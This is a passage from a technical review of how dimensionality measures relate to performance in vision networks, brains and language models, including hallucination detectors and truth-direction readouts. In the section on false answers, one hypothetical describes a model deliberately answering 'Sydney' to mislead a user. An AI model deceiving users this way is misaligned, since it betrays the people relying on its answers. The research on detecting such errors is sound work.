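A power law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, so researchers fit a line and read α from its slope. The hundredth component has a tenth of the variance of the tenth component if α is 1, and a hundredth if α is 2. Agrawal and colleagues, who proposed the score in 2022, argued that the best representations have an α near 1, partly because, in theory, an α of 1 is optimal for linear models when there are infinitely many dimensions.

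The weakness of α-ReQ is that many networks' spectra do not follow a power law. Arputharaj and colleagues found spectra that were nearly flat over most components and then dropped sharply, so the slope depended on which components they included in the fit. Among networks with α below 1, accuracy fell on three datasets as α approached 1, when it should have risen. In one comparison by Garrido and colleagues, choosing the learning rate by α-ReQ gave an accuracy of 36.2%, while choosing it by RankMe gave 59.7%. They measured the two scores and the accuracy on projector outputs, where they found that the power-law assumption fails.

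Training a network for a particular task can also make the score meaningless. Ghosh and colleagues trained a ResNet without labels and found that the variances of its features closely followed a power law. When they trained it further to name objects, its accuracy improved, but the power law no longer fitted well, so α no longer described the network's features.

More troublingly, RankMe can rise while a network loses something it has learned. Kakati (2026), in *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, trained small networks on artificial images generated from three known factors, two for shape and one for energy. Throughout training, Kakati froze copies of each network and measured how well a linear readout could recover the factors. In nine of ten runs with the default settings, the readout improved, then abruptly got worse and never returned to its peak, while RankMe rose over the same period.

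Part of the reason is that RankMe does not subtract the mean. If the cigar-shaped cloud with variances of 8, 1 and 1 is centred 10 units from the origin along a fourth axis, RankMe is about 2.6. Moving the centre to 5 units from the origin raises RankMe to about 3.2, although the points' spread around the centre stays the same. In Kakati's networks, the mean's share of the features also shrank during training, but RankMe still rose in 11 of 13 declining runs after Kakati subtracted the mean. A network can also spread its variance more evenly while the direction that carries a useful factor becomes harder to read.

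Choosing the saved copy with the highest RankMe worked no better than choosing the last one. In runs that declined, the share of factor variance that the readout could explain was typically 0.21 lower for the copy with the highest RankMe than for the best available copy. The failure may be specific to this setup, which used one image generator and a simplified version of one training method. Networks trained to reconstruct missing parts of the same images did not decline.

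### Comparing networks with the visual cortex

If networks and brains solved recognition the same way, their dimensionality might change similarly from stage to stage. In fMRI recordings of people viewing natural scenes, Ghosh and colleagues found that effective rank rose along the visual hierarchy, with a correlation of 0.69 between an area's effective rank and its position in the hierarchy.

*Dimensionality Mismatch Between Brains and Artificial Neural Networks* compares linear and nonlinear measures of dimensionality in brains and networks. In the human brain, both measures rose along the ventral visual stream, the series of areas most involved in recognising objects. In most networks, linear dimensionality also rose, but only when the analysis pooled their features. Their nonlinear dimensionality collapsed in the later layers.

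The study interprets this collapse as excessive compression that makes networks less flexible than brains. This is possible, but the collapse occurs where Ansuini and colleagues found that lower intrinsic dimensionality went with better recognition. A network that only has to name categories may lose little by discarding other details, whereas the visual cortex also supports actions, memories and judgements that depend on them. Measurement noise could also contribute to the difference between networks and brains. A network usually gives the same response to the same picture, but fMRI signals vary, and this noise can inflate dimensionality estimates based on nearest neighbours. If higher visual areas give noisier signals, their dimensionality will appear to rise.

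Results from rats suggest a closer resemblance between brains and networks. *Prune and distill* (2022) applied the estimator from the 2019 network study to four visual areas in anaesthetised rats, using 38 views of each of 10 objects. It reports that rat visual cortex and deep networks reformat image information in similar ways. The difference from the human result could come from the species, the anaesthesia, the pictures or the recording method.

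In *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked whether dimensionality predicts which networks most resemble the brain. They used each network's features to predict people's fMRI responses to natural scenes, and used the features of one network to predict those of another. Networks that were more accurate on ImageNet predicted brain responses better and were more similar to the most accurate network in the study.

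Lower local intrinsic dimension was associated with higher accuracy, greater similarity to the best network and better prediction of the brain. These links were strongest when the researchers estimated dimensionality from small neighbourhoods, and they weakened and sometimes changed sign with larger ones. Most of the work used the ConvNeXt family, but the links also held across 51 networks from four families.

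This does not contradict Elmoznino and Bonner's finding that networks with higher embedding dimensionality predict visual cortex activity better. Yu and colleagues' "global" dimensionality is estimated from larger neighbourhoods, which is still different from counting linear axes.

Network size is a more serious complication. In the data from Yu and colleagues, the logarithm of the number of parameters correlated at 0.95 with accuracy and at −0.76 with local dimension. Even if accuracy and local dimension were linked only through size, they would therefore have a correlation of about −0.72. Arputharaj and colleagues found that intrinsic dimensionality usually remained informative after they controlled for size, which suggests that size is not the whole explanation. However, they did not test agreement with the brain.

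Yu and colleagues describe the correlation between dimensionality and brain agreement as negative in their main text, but as positive in every participant in an appendix. The appendix may contain a wording error, since they present its result as support for the main finding.

### From human cortex to artificial networks

These comparisons all concern images, but the cortex also turns what a person sees into decisions and movements. In *Multitask representations in the human cortex transform along a sensory-to-motor hierarchy*, Ito and Murray studied fMRI recordings of 24 people who performed 26 tasks, including arithmetic, visual search and watching films. The tasks had 45 conditions in total. For each of 360 cortical regions, they measured how similar the activity patterns were for every pair of conditions, then calculated the participation ratio of the resulting similarity matrix.

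Dimensionality fell from sensory areas to association areas, which lie between the sensory and motor ends of the hierarchy, and then rose towards motor areas. The fall was clearer than the rise. Ito and Murray contrast this pattern with image networks, in which dimensionality usually rises and then falls.

The researchers reproduced the human pattern in networks with ten hidden layers, trained to convert activity from a visual region into activity from a motor region. The result depended on the size of the random starting weights. With large weights, the hidden layers largely preserved the visual patterns and most of the change happened at the final step, which is called *lazy* learning. With small weights, training had to build new features in the hidden layers, which is called *rich* learning. Only the rich networks compressed the patterns and then expanded them, and their hidden layers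 resembled the human cortex more closely overall.

Rich learning does not explain why image networks show the reverse pattern. Ito and Murray's networks were linear and had to reproduce motor activity that was already fairly high-dimensional, so the training target partly guaranteed that dimensionality would rise at the end. An image network's output only has to identify a category. The studies also measured dimensionality differently. Ansuini and colleagues measured intrinsic dimensionality across photographs, while Ito and Murray measured the participation ratio across tasks. Two objects that evoke very different patterns in a visual area count as two points in an analysis across photographs but may belong to a single condition in an analysis across tasks.

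The low dimensionality in association areas may also have a technical cause. Across regions, dimensionality correlated at 0.94 with how accurately a decoder could identify the task from the fMRI signal. If the signal is less reliable in association areas, both measures will be lower there, even if the underlying neural activity is no simpler.

These differences make it risky to base a network's design on a finding about the brain. Dimensionality would rise with depth in a network modeled on the results from the human visual areas, but it would fall and then rise in one modeled on Ito and Murray's results. Either design could be wrong for a network that only names objects. A sounder comparison would use the same tasks, stimuli and measure for people and networks, then test whether changing a network's dimensionality changes its performance.

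There is still no evidence on whether dimensionality predicts flexible behaviour on new tasks. Ito and Murray suggest that low-dimensional patterns in association areas help people reuse what they know, in line with earlier work on abstract representations. They could not test this because their 26 tasks were not systematic combinations of shared parts. With tasks built that way, researchers could hold out some combinations and test whether compression in the middle layers of a network, or in association cortex, predicts success on them.

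## Whether dimensionality tracks ability in language models

An image network usually performs one task, whereas a language model can answer science questions, write code and judge whether a film review is favourable. Language models therefore allow a broader test of whether dimensionality correlates with ability. With language models, researchers must also decide which hidden states to measure.

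Most studies measure dimensionality over one of two sets of hidden states. Some use only the last token from each of thousands of texts. In models that process text from left to right, only the last token's hidden state can reflect the whole text, so this set shows how differently a layer represents different texts. Other studies use every token of a single text, which shows how differently the layer represents the parts of that text. The two choices have produced opposite results for the same layers.

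### A peak in the middle layers

In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) studied five models from different families (OPT, Llama 3, Pythia, OLMo and Mistral), each with about 7 billion parameters, 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. They used the last token of each 20-word passage, drawn in batches of 10,000 from novels, Wikipedia and the Pile, a mixed collection of texts.

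To estimate intrinsic dimensionality, they compared the distances from each point to its k-th and 2k-th nearest neighbours, usually with k around 32. The estimate is roughly:

intrinsic dimensionality ≈ ln 2 / ln(r₂ₖ / rₖ)

If the 64th neighbour is 5% further away than the 32nd, the estimated dimensionality is about 14. If it is only 3% further away, the estimate rises to about 23. Using these more distant neighbours makes the estimate less sensitive to noise than using the ratio of distances to the two nearest.

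All five models had a peak in intrinsic dimensionality. It began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20, except in OPT, where it ran from about layer 17 to layer 23. When the researchers shuffled the words of each collection, which preserves word frequencies but destroys grammar and meaning, dimensionality stayed low in every layer. Untrained models had no peak either, and in Pythia the peak grew during training. Text length made little difference. Passages of 128 tokens gave very similar results in the two models retested, and *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) reproduced the peak with 100-word texts.

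As dimensionality rose toward its peak, probes became worse at recovering a sentence's length or the particular words in it, but better at detecting two swapped words, a random word in place of a noun or verb, and two clauses in the wrong order. Accuracy on these harder tests reached or approached its maximum within the peak. The accuracy of linear readouts for the sentiment of film reviews and the toxicity of comments also levelled off there.

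Dimensionality then fell in the later layers, but accuracy on these tests mostly held steady, so a layer does not need high dimensionality to support such readouts. The peak seems to mark where the model extracts grammar and meaning, rather than how much of either it can represent. *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* (Cheng and Antonello, 2024) found that a layer's intrinsic dimensionality also corresponds closely to how well it predicts people's brain responses to language.

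Cheng and colleagues used average surprisal to compare the models' ability. Surprisal is minus the logarithm of the probability a model gave to the token that came next, so better models have lower surprisal. Models whose peak came earlier tended to have lower surprisal (rank correlation 0.65, P = 0.01). Models with a higher peak did too, but the evidence was weak (correlation −0.46, P = 0.09).

Both correlations use 15 points, one for each pairing of a model with a text collection. But each model's peak began at nearly the same layer in all three collections, so the correlation with peak position is effectively based on five models, one of which had a much later peak than the others. The models are about equally large, so size cannot explain the link, but differences in their design or training data could produce both an earlier peak and better predictions.

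The height of the peak does not reliably increase with model size. It did in three Pythia models, though it grew much more between 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters than between 6.9 and 12 billion. But *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a peak of about 19 to 22 in all six models it examined, although their hidden states had from 768 to 2,048 numbers.

### How repeated words change the estimate

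A hidden state depends heavily on the token it represents, so the mix of final words in a set of texts can alter the measured dimensionality. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026) compared 10,000 texts ending in nouns with 10,000 ending in prepositions. In the model Qwen3-8B, nouns had higher intrinsic dimensionality across nearly every layer. But the noun set contained more than 2,600 different words and the preposition set only about 43. When both sets were limited to 25 words, with 400 texts per word, prepositions had the higher dimensionality.

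The reversal occurs because hidden states for the same word usually lie closer to one another than to those for other words. The estimate used distances up to the 128th neighbour. In the unmatched sets, an average preposition appeared about 230 times, so all 128 neighbours could be the same preposition in other contexts. An average noun appeared about four times, so almost all its neighbours were other nouns. The analysis was therefore comparing variation between contexts for prepositions with variation between words for nouns.

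Osman and colleagues derived the point at which an estimate starts to shift from one kind of variation to the other:

number of different final words = number of texts / rank of the farthest neighbour used

For 10,000 texts and the 128th neighbour, the formula gives 78 words. It has no adjustable parameters, and it matched the observed shift at every neighbourhood size tested.

Repeated words don't explain the middle-layer peak, because every layer processed the same passages and shuffling removed the peak without changing word frequencies. Repetition may contribute to a smaller peak that Cheng and colleagues saw near the output. Hidden states for the same word cluster less tightly in the last layers, so dimensionality estimates there can reflect more of the differences between words. Anyone comparing dimensionality across subjects or languages would also need to match the passages' final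 words.

### A valley in the same layers

Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, measured all the tokens of one text and found that their main score, prompt entropy, dipped in the middle layers instead. Prompt entropy is the entropy of how the squared length of a text's hidden states is divided among the axes. It resembles the logarithm of an effective rank, but is calculated without subtracting the mean. Among Pythia models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters, the dip was deeper in larger models.

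Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, traced this valley to a single token. In the middle layers, the hidden state of the marker at the start of the text can become hundreds or thousands of times longer than the others. If a text has 100 tokens whose hidden states are equally long and all perpendicular to one another, the exponential of the entropy is 100. Making the first hidden state 100 times longer lowers this figure to about 1.1, even though the other 99 have not changed.

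The team confirmed the cause by removing the part of Llama 3's computation that enlarges the first token's hidden state. The entropy then stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 instead of dropping to 0.02. They think the large activation helps the model limit the mixing of information between tokens, so the valley may still matter for how the model works, but it is poor evidence that the model has compressed the meaning of the text. Analyses of last tokens leave out the first token, which is why the same layers can show a peak in one analysis and a valley in another.

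The middle layers produce useful representations. Skean and colleagues tested every layer on 32 tasks, such as classifying messages and grouping articles by subject, and some middle layer beat the last one on nearly every task. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%. This advantage applies to tasks that take a hidden state as input. For generating text, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that models benefit from their full depth.

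Several geometric scores tracked these differences between layers. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, layers with lower prompt entropy tended to perform better. Performance was more strongly related, though, to curvature, which measures how sharply the hidden states turn from one token to the next, and to two scores for how well a representation withstands typing errors. In BERT, which reads text in both directions, the strongest relationships were with a different error-based score and the entropy across texts.

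These correlations compare layers of one model, so they could help an engineer choose a layer but not rank models. They can also easily arise by coincidence, because if task performance peaks halfway through a network, any quantity that rises or falls there will correlate with it, including the length of the first token's hidden-state vector.

Prompt entropy also rises with text length. Skean and colleagues found that dividing it by its maximum possible value slowed this growth but did not stop it. Replacing words with random tokens raised entropy, especially in the early layers, whereas Cheng and colleagues found that shuffling text lowered intrinsic dimensionality. A high value therefore does not always mean that a model is processing a text more extensively.

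### Expansion and compression during training

In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tracked effective rank through training. They used saved copies of Pythia and OLMo-2 models and measured the last layer's hidden states for the last tokens of about 15,000 web texts. The models' prediction error fell almost steadily throughout pretraining, the long stage in which they learn to predict text, but effective rank did not.

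| Phase of pretraining | Effective rank | What the models could do |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | Falls sharply | Produce repetitive text that ignores the context |
| Expansion | Rises two- to threefold | Match the statistics of short word sequences in the training data |
| Compression | Falls | Answer many more trivia questions |

The phases appeared in models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. In the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, they persisted when the researchers changed the number and length of the texts.

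Token frequency may help cause these phases. Li and colleagues built a simple linear model that had to choose among more tokens than it had dimensions. It learned to separate common tokens first, and its representation expanded. Rare tokens separated later and reused the strongest directions, which lowered the effective rank. The compression phase disappeared when all tokens were equally common or the model had enough dimensions for all of them.

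Across checkpoints saved during the training of six models, effective rank correlated negatively with accuracy on multiple-choice science questions, with coefficients between −0.62 and −0.89. Accuracy rose both in the expansion phase, when rank increases, and in the compression phase, when it falls, so a study that covered only expansion would find a positive correlation. Because rank and accuracy both change with training time, the negative correlation does not show that low rank makes a model better at science.

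A more direct experiment removed the ten highest-variance directions from the hidden states of the Pythia model with 1 billion parameters. The model then answered 85% of the science questions correctly, compared with 84% before. With only those ten directions, it scored 23%, about what guessing would give. Its accuracy on this test depended on directions that carry little variance, much as a readout for XOR can depend on neuron C's weak response.

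During later training of a Llama-based model with 8 billion parameters, effective rank rose while the model learned to imitate example answers, and rose further while it learned which of two answers people preferred. Effective rank fell during reinforcement learning that rewarded verifiably correct answers.

As the rank fell over 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning, the model became more likely to solve competition mathematics problems at least once in 16 attempts. With 256 attempts, the earlier version did better, which suggests that the trained model explored fewer kinds of solution. Li and colleagues describe their findings as mainly correlational, and in this experiment they did not vary the rank while keeping the training the same.

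### Models trained to reason

Reinforcement learning of this kind is a common way to train models that write out a chain of reasoning before answering. The fall in rank might mean that reasoning models have lower dimensionality, but Skean and colleagues found higher prompt entropy, which suggests higher dimensionality, in Qwen 2.5-Math than in the general model Qwen 2.5. The mathematical version was trained on both extra mathematical text and worked reasoning, so either could be responsible. The rank and entropy measurements also use different sets of tokens.

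The choice of token may matter even more in reasoning models. *Right Makes Might* (2026) compared the hidden states of several correct attempts at the same problem. The states were dispersed along the reasoning chain, where each attempt proceeded differently, but became more alike at a particular "anchor" token. The researchers then trained models with a reward for making these final states more similar, which worked only with a specific choice of token, layer and strength. This is a rare case of deliberately changing a reasoning model's geometry, although it changed similarity at one token and not the number of dimensions.

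Dimensionality may not change much within a chain of reasoning. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) reports that intrinsic dimensionality stays constant from step to step, and that several nonlinear methods give the same result. If that holds generally, evaluators could not use changes in dimensionality to tell how far a model had progressed through a problem.

Sampling limits what some of these studies can show. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) analysed school mathematics problems by pooling at most 30 generated tokens from each of 50 questions, which gives no more than 1,500 hidden states per layer. Thirty tokens may cover only the start of a reasoning chain, and a state's nearest neighbours may come from the same answer. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) uses "intrinsic dimensionality" differently,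 to mean the number of adjustable parameters a model needs to learn a task, which does not directly measure the dimensionality of its hidden states.

### What a dimensionality figure adds to a benchmark score

So far, there is little sign that measuring dimensionality helps an evaluator who already has benchmark scores better predict what a model can do. *Diff-eRank* (2024) proposes a rank-based score that rises with size in OPT models from 125 million to 13 billion parameters. The improvement in prediction error also rises with size, so an evaluator could learn the same thing from the error alone.

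In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026), Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues ran the most systematic test. They trained 108 small models, with 4 to 75 million parameters, on varying amounts of data and with different training settings. They mainly measured the effective rank of the unembedding matrix, the weights that convert the final hidden state into a score for each possible next token.

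The best models usually had high effective rank, but so did many poor ones. Among models with 28 million parameters and almost the same prediction error, effective rank ranged from about 40% to 80% of the maximum. Larger training batches raised it whether or not they improved the model. Error on familiar kinds of text predicted error on programming code much better than effective rank did. The effective rank of the last layer's hidden states varied little across models and did not account for differences in performance.

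Rank did reveal one weakness that ordinary scores missed. Some of the smallest models predicted text well despite a very low rank, but became much worse when the researchers stored the weights at lower precision to save memory. A very low rank could warn evaluators of this problem early, though they could also test the compressed model directly.

Dimensionality might instead help decide when a small model should pass an individual question to a larger one. *Structure, Association, and Decision Value* (2026) tested this on judging whether one sentence follows from another in 15 African languages. Effective rank correlated at −0.127 with how much probability the larger model would add to the right answer, so it accounted for less than 2% of the variation. The small model's own confidence, which is easier to obtain, predicted whether the larger model would give a different answer, but effective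 rank did not.

Dimensionality can also differ between two networks that always give the same outputs, and therefore the same benchmark scores. If hidden states have variances of 8, 1 and 1, multiplying the second and third coordinates by about 2.8 and dividing the next layer's weights on them by the same amount leaves the output unchanged. But it makes the variances equal and raises the participation ratio from 1.5 to 3. Language models normalise their hidden states at many points, which rules out this rescaling there but not everywhere. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026) argues that a component count has to stay the same under such output-preserving changes before anyone can treat it as a property of the model.

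The geometry of a model's representations may still hold information that benchmark scores lack. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) examined 25 copies of BERT that differed only in their random starting weights. The structure of their representations after pretraining predicted which copies would later do better on two language tasks. The study measured structure rather than dimensionality, but researchers could test dimensionality in a similar way. They could take models with the same size, training data and benchmark score, then check whether dimensionality predicts which ones do better on tasks outside the benchmark.

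## Whether dimensionality shows that a model's answer is false

A benchmark score measures a model's average performance, but users also need to know which individual answers are wrong. The text of a fluent answer gives few clues. The hidden states behind it might give more, and several research teams have looked for signs of error in the dimensionality of those states.

A readout of hidden states could detect a false answer, an uncertain answer or a deliberate lie. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia. A model that replies "Sydney" with high probability is wrong without being uncertain. A model that splits its probability between Sydney and Canberra and happens to output Canberra is uncertain but right. A model that would normally answer Canberra but says Sydney to mislead the user is lying. Detecting lies is a separate problem from detecting false answers, because a model can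 give a false answer without intending to deceive.

Studies of false answers, which researchers often call *hallucinations*, usually score a detector by its AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen false answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

### Higher dimensionality around false answers

The idea that false answers have higher dimensionality goes back to Yin, Srinivasa and Chang (2024), in *Characterizing Truthfulness in Large Language Model Generations with Local Intrinsic Dimension*. They took 2,000 questions from each of four collections and had two Llama 2 models, a family released in 2023, answer them. To score one answer, they followed these steps:

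1. Take the hidden state of the answer's last token at a middle layer.
2. Find its 500 nearest neighbours among the hidden states of the other answers.
3. Calculate the local intrinsic dimension from the distances to those neighbours. The more alike the distances, the higher the value.
4. Repeat with neighbourhoods of different sizes and extrapolate to a neighbourhood of size zero, which corrects for uneven density.

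On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the average dimensionality was 8.7 for true answers and 12.0 for false ones. On CoQA, where each question comes with a passage of text, the averages were 14.0 and 16.1. True answers on CoQA therefore had a higher average than false answers on TriviaQA, so a threshold set on one collection would fail on the other.

The table compares average AUROC over the four collections with that of other methods, when the prompt contained no worked examples.

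| Method | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Local intrinsic dimension | 0.746 | 0.764 |
| Disagreement in meaning among ten sampled answers | 0.694 | 0.736 |
| Classifier trained on 3,000 labelled hidden states | 0.614 | 0.618 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.540 | 0.576 |

The method needed no labels and only one answer per question. Its advantage was weaker when the prompt included five worked examples. It then scored at most 0.01 higher than disagreement among samples, and scored lower in one of four comparisons.

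Yin and colleagues explain the result as a mixture of human text in the prompt and model text in the answer. They suggest that a true answer stays close to natural human language, while a false one adds the model's own, more complicated patterns. To test this, they gave the model the first half of a correct answer and let it finish. The mixed answers usually had higher dimensionality than either the human answer or the model's own.

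Their printed example, which asked who played the title role in the Flint films, is less clear. At the last token, the mixed answer ("James Garner") had a value of 6.98, against 4.79 for the correct answer ("James Coburn") and 5.05 for the model's own wrong answer ("John Cusack"). But averaged over all the tokens, the mixed answer had the lowest value of the three. The explanation also has a gap, because a model's true answer is also model text after a human prompt, so mixing cannot by itself separate true answers from false ones.

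Yin and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter model to follow instructions, using 3,000 steps on 756 kinds of task. On two of the question collections, its accuracy and the total local dimension of its answers both tended to rise during training, and some temporary drops in accuracy coincided with drops in dimension. So although higher dimensionality was associated with false answers within one model, it was associated with better performance across successive versions of that model. A threshold set before this training could therefore flag more answers as false afterwards, even though fewer were.

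### Later tests of the measure

Two later teams could not reproduce the detection scores. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, tested the method on five question datasets, including three that Yin and colleagues had used. The average AUROC was 0.53 for a Llama 3.1 model and 0.56 for a Mistral model. On TriviaQA, it was 0.50 for both.

The test setup probably explains part of the fall. Disagreement among samples also did worse in these tests than in the earlier ones, averaging 0.53 on the Llama model. That model often kept writing after it had answered, so the last token could belong to a repetition or a change of subject. When Wang, Cao and colleagues cut each answer off after its first sentence, every method improved. Yin and colleagues' rule, which chooses the layer after the one with the highest total dimension, also picked layers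 far from the best.

*The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the other test, which found an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.58 in nine models. Each model was given ready-made correct and incorrect answers to questions from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. This test was harder in at least two ways. It used 20 neighbours, although Yin and colleagues had found that detection improved with more. Also, a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question probably have similar hidden states, so they share many neighbours and get similar dimensionality estimates.

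The way the original study labelled answers may have made dimensionality seem better at detecting false ones. Yin and colleagues counted an answer as true if its ROUGE-L score, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, was at least 0.5. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "The capital of France is Paris" scores only 0.29 on the usual version of ROUGE-L, because five of its six words are not in the reference. A measure that responds to long or unusual answers could therefore seem to detect false ones. Yin and colleagues report that their results held under other labelling rules, but Wang, Cao and colleagues used exact matches and a language model as judge and found almost no signal.

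It is also unclear whether a high value means high dimensionality. Detection worked best when the number of neighbours was close to the size of the whole collection, so the best estimates were hardly local. Suppose four answers lie on a straight line, and three of them are at distances of 10, 11 and 12 from the fourth. The line has one dimension, but the formula gives 7.4 for the fourth answer because its neighbours are all about equally far away. A high value may therefore only mean that an answer is unlike the others.

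### Disagreement and conflict

Other detectors measure dimensionality over different sets of hidden states. *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) samples ten answers to the same question and calculates the effective rank of their ten hidden states. If all ten states are identical, the effective rank is 1. If nine are identical and one is equally long but perpendicular to them, it is about 1.8, and if they are split evenly between two such perpendicular states, it is 2. The effective rank is therefore roughly the number of different answers in the sample.

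The method's average AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.78 in three models, the highest of the six methods tested, but the next best was within 0.003 in each model. Because the method measures uncertainty, it can miss errors that a model makes confidently. Ten confident replies of "Sydney" would have an effective rank near 1 even if that answer were wrong. Wang, Wei and colleagues acknowledge that models also make errors when uncertainty is low, for example when what they have learned is wrong or out of date.

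Raimondi, Evangelista and colleagues (2026), in *D-Score*, look for conflict within a single text. They put the hidden states of all its tokens in a matrix and count the singular values that are not much smaller than the largest:

D-Score = number of singular values σᵢ for which σ₁ / σᵢ ≤ τ

If the singular values are 10, 8, 4 and 1 and the tolerance τ is 3, the score is 3, because three of the values exceed the tolerance. Raimondi and colleagues propose that when a text contradicts something the model has learned, the model's hidden states carry traces of both the claim and the evidence against it. If those traces are strong enough and point in new directions, the score rises. They prove this for the ideal case where the new directions are perpendicular to the old ones.

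Raimondi and colleagues report that the score beat other detectors on two datasets and three models. They say it can find only errors that leave such a trace, so it should miss a false claim that nothing else in the model contradicts. Text length could distort the score, as it could other measures taken over the tokens of one text. A longer text also contains more claims, and a single false one makes the whole text count as false. The score also depends on the largest singular value, which in some middle layers may come almost entirely from the unusually large hidden state of the first token.

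### The dimensionality of a signal

None of these measures depends on what the directions encode. Cho and colleagues instead asked how many dimensions of a hidden state separate correct answers from incorrect ones. They studied eleven models from five families, with 124 million to 14 billion parameters.

Suppose that a model's hidden states vary equally along 21 perpendicular axes. Twenty of them reflect features such as topic and wording. Along the last axis, true answers sit at +1 and false answers at −1. The participation ratio, which measures the dimensionality of the whole representation, is 21, but the signal for truth occupies only one axis.

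Cho and colleagues picked directions by how strongly they vary with the labels, rather than by how much they vary overall. They then trained readouts on the first 1 to 32 of these directions. Accuracy on held-out TruthfulQA questions peaked at 2 to 8 dimensions in every model, although the hidden states had at least 768.

| Model | AUROC with 1 dimension | AUROC at the peak | AUROC with 32 dimensions |
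|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 0.718 | 0.758 (3 dimensions) | 0.621 |
| Qwen2, 7 billion | 0.828 | 0.896 (5 dimensions) | 0.843 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 0.927 | 0.951 (2 dimensions) | 0.939 |

The earlier calculation for a readout with few training examples predicts the decline after the peak. The location of the peak therefore depends partly on the amount of training data. The curve around the peak is fairly flat, and a single dimension came within 0.07 of the best score in every model.

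Like the readout in that calculation, the detector simply assigned each new answer to the nearer of two class averages, one for correct answers and one for incorrect ones. In the low-dimensional subspace, it matched a trained readout to within about 0.02. The final decision uses only one dimension, an answer's position along the line joining the averages. The other dimensions help to find the best direction for that line.

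At the layers where detection worked best, the whole representation had an intrinsic dimensionality of about 8 to 12. Cho and colleagues compared this with the signal's 2 to 8 dimensions, but those are a count of straight axes, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Across layers and models, lower intrinsic dimensionality was associated with better detection, but it accounted for only 18% of the variation, and the direction of the signal mattered more.

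Shifting a model's hidden states along the direction also changed how often it answered wrongly. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model, pushing them one way raised the share of wrong answers to 61%, and pushing them the other way lowered it to 52%. Random directions had almost no effect. A separate test swapped parts of the hidden states of correct and incorrect answers and located the signal in at most five dimensions. However, that test measured changes in a classifier's output on stored hidden states, so it does not show how many dimensions the model itself uses.

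This kind of readout can detect confident errors, which measures of uncertainty miss. On TruthfulQA with the Qwen2 model, using the distance to the two averages achieved an AUROC of 0.93, while asking the model whether an answer was true achieved 0.48. On three ordinary question sets, both methods scored above 0.9 and neither was consistently better.

The high scores come from answers that the researchers supplied. On multiple-choice questions, the AUROC was 0.96 for supplied answers but only 0.69 for answers the model had chosen itself. Anyone who wanted to catch a model's errors in use would be judging answers the model had chosen.

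### Choosing a layer

Dimensionality may be more useful for choosing which layer to train a classifier on. Wang, Cao and colleagues trained a small classifier on the hidden states of each layer and found that the best layer was always somewhere in the middle, but varied between models and question sets. To choose a layer without training a classifier for every one, they used the two-neighbour ratio to estimate each layer's intrinsic dimensionality across many answers. Dimensionality often had one peak in the middle layers and a higher one near the output. They chose the first peak that wasn't soon followed by higher values.

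| Way of choosing the layer | Llama 3.1, questions | Mistral, questions | Llama 3.1, summaries | Mistral, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First peak in dimensionality | 0.725 | 0.853 | 0.608 | 0.771 |
| Highest dimensionality | 0.684 | 0.807 | 0.600 | 0.734 |
| Lowest error of a classifier on validation data | 0.725 | 0.846 | 0.591 | 0.712 |

Choosing the first peak worked better than choosing the highest one. On questions, it did about as well as training classifiers and comparing their errors, and took a third of the time. On summaries, it did better than that method. Wang, Cao and colleagues suggest that the first peak reflects abstract meaning, while the later one reflects the particular words the model is about to produce. This fits the earlier finding that probes for grammar and meaning reach or approach their best accuracy around the middle-layer peak.

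Here dimensionality is a property of a layer, and a classifier trained on labelled answers detects the false ones. When the team cut answers off after one sentence, true and false answers became easier to tell apart, but the intrinsic dimensionality of the chosen layers barely changed. This suggests that detection and dimensionality are largely separate.

### How far a readout transfers

A direction that separates true from false on one set of questions may fail on another. When Cho and colleagues trained readouts on TruthfulQA and tested them on three other sets, the average AUROC ranged from 0.39 to 0.66 across eight models. On a fourth set, the readouts scored below chance in all six models listed, from 0.18 to 0.47, while readouts trained on that set scored about 0.98 or more. The signal was present in both TruthfulQA and the fourth set, but its directions in the two sets were nearly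 perpendicular.

Training on several sets at once raised the AUROC on an unseen set to between 0.73 and 0.91 in the five models tuned to follow instructions. It hardly helped the three GPT-2 models, which were smaller and not tuned to follow instructions, so either difference could be the reason.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, used simpler statements to find out where transfer breaks down. They report four kinds of limit, mainly from a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters:

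- **Layer.** In layers 4 to 10, a readout trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect on similar statements but got nearly every negated one backwards. It may have registered that Paris and France belong together, which makes a sentence true without "not" and false with it. By the middle layers, the readout handled both.
- **Type of task.** Truth became readable in early to middle layers for simple facts, but only later for arithmetic.
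- **Difficulty.** A readout trained on statements about how many of two cities were in a country scored 0.57 when the list had five cities. One trained on the longer lists reached 0.82, so the hidden states did contain a signal.
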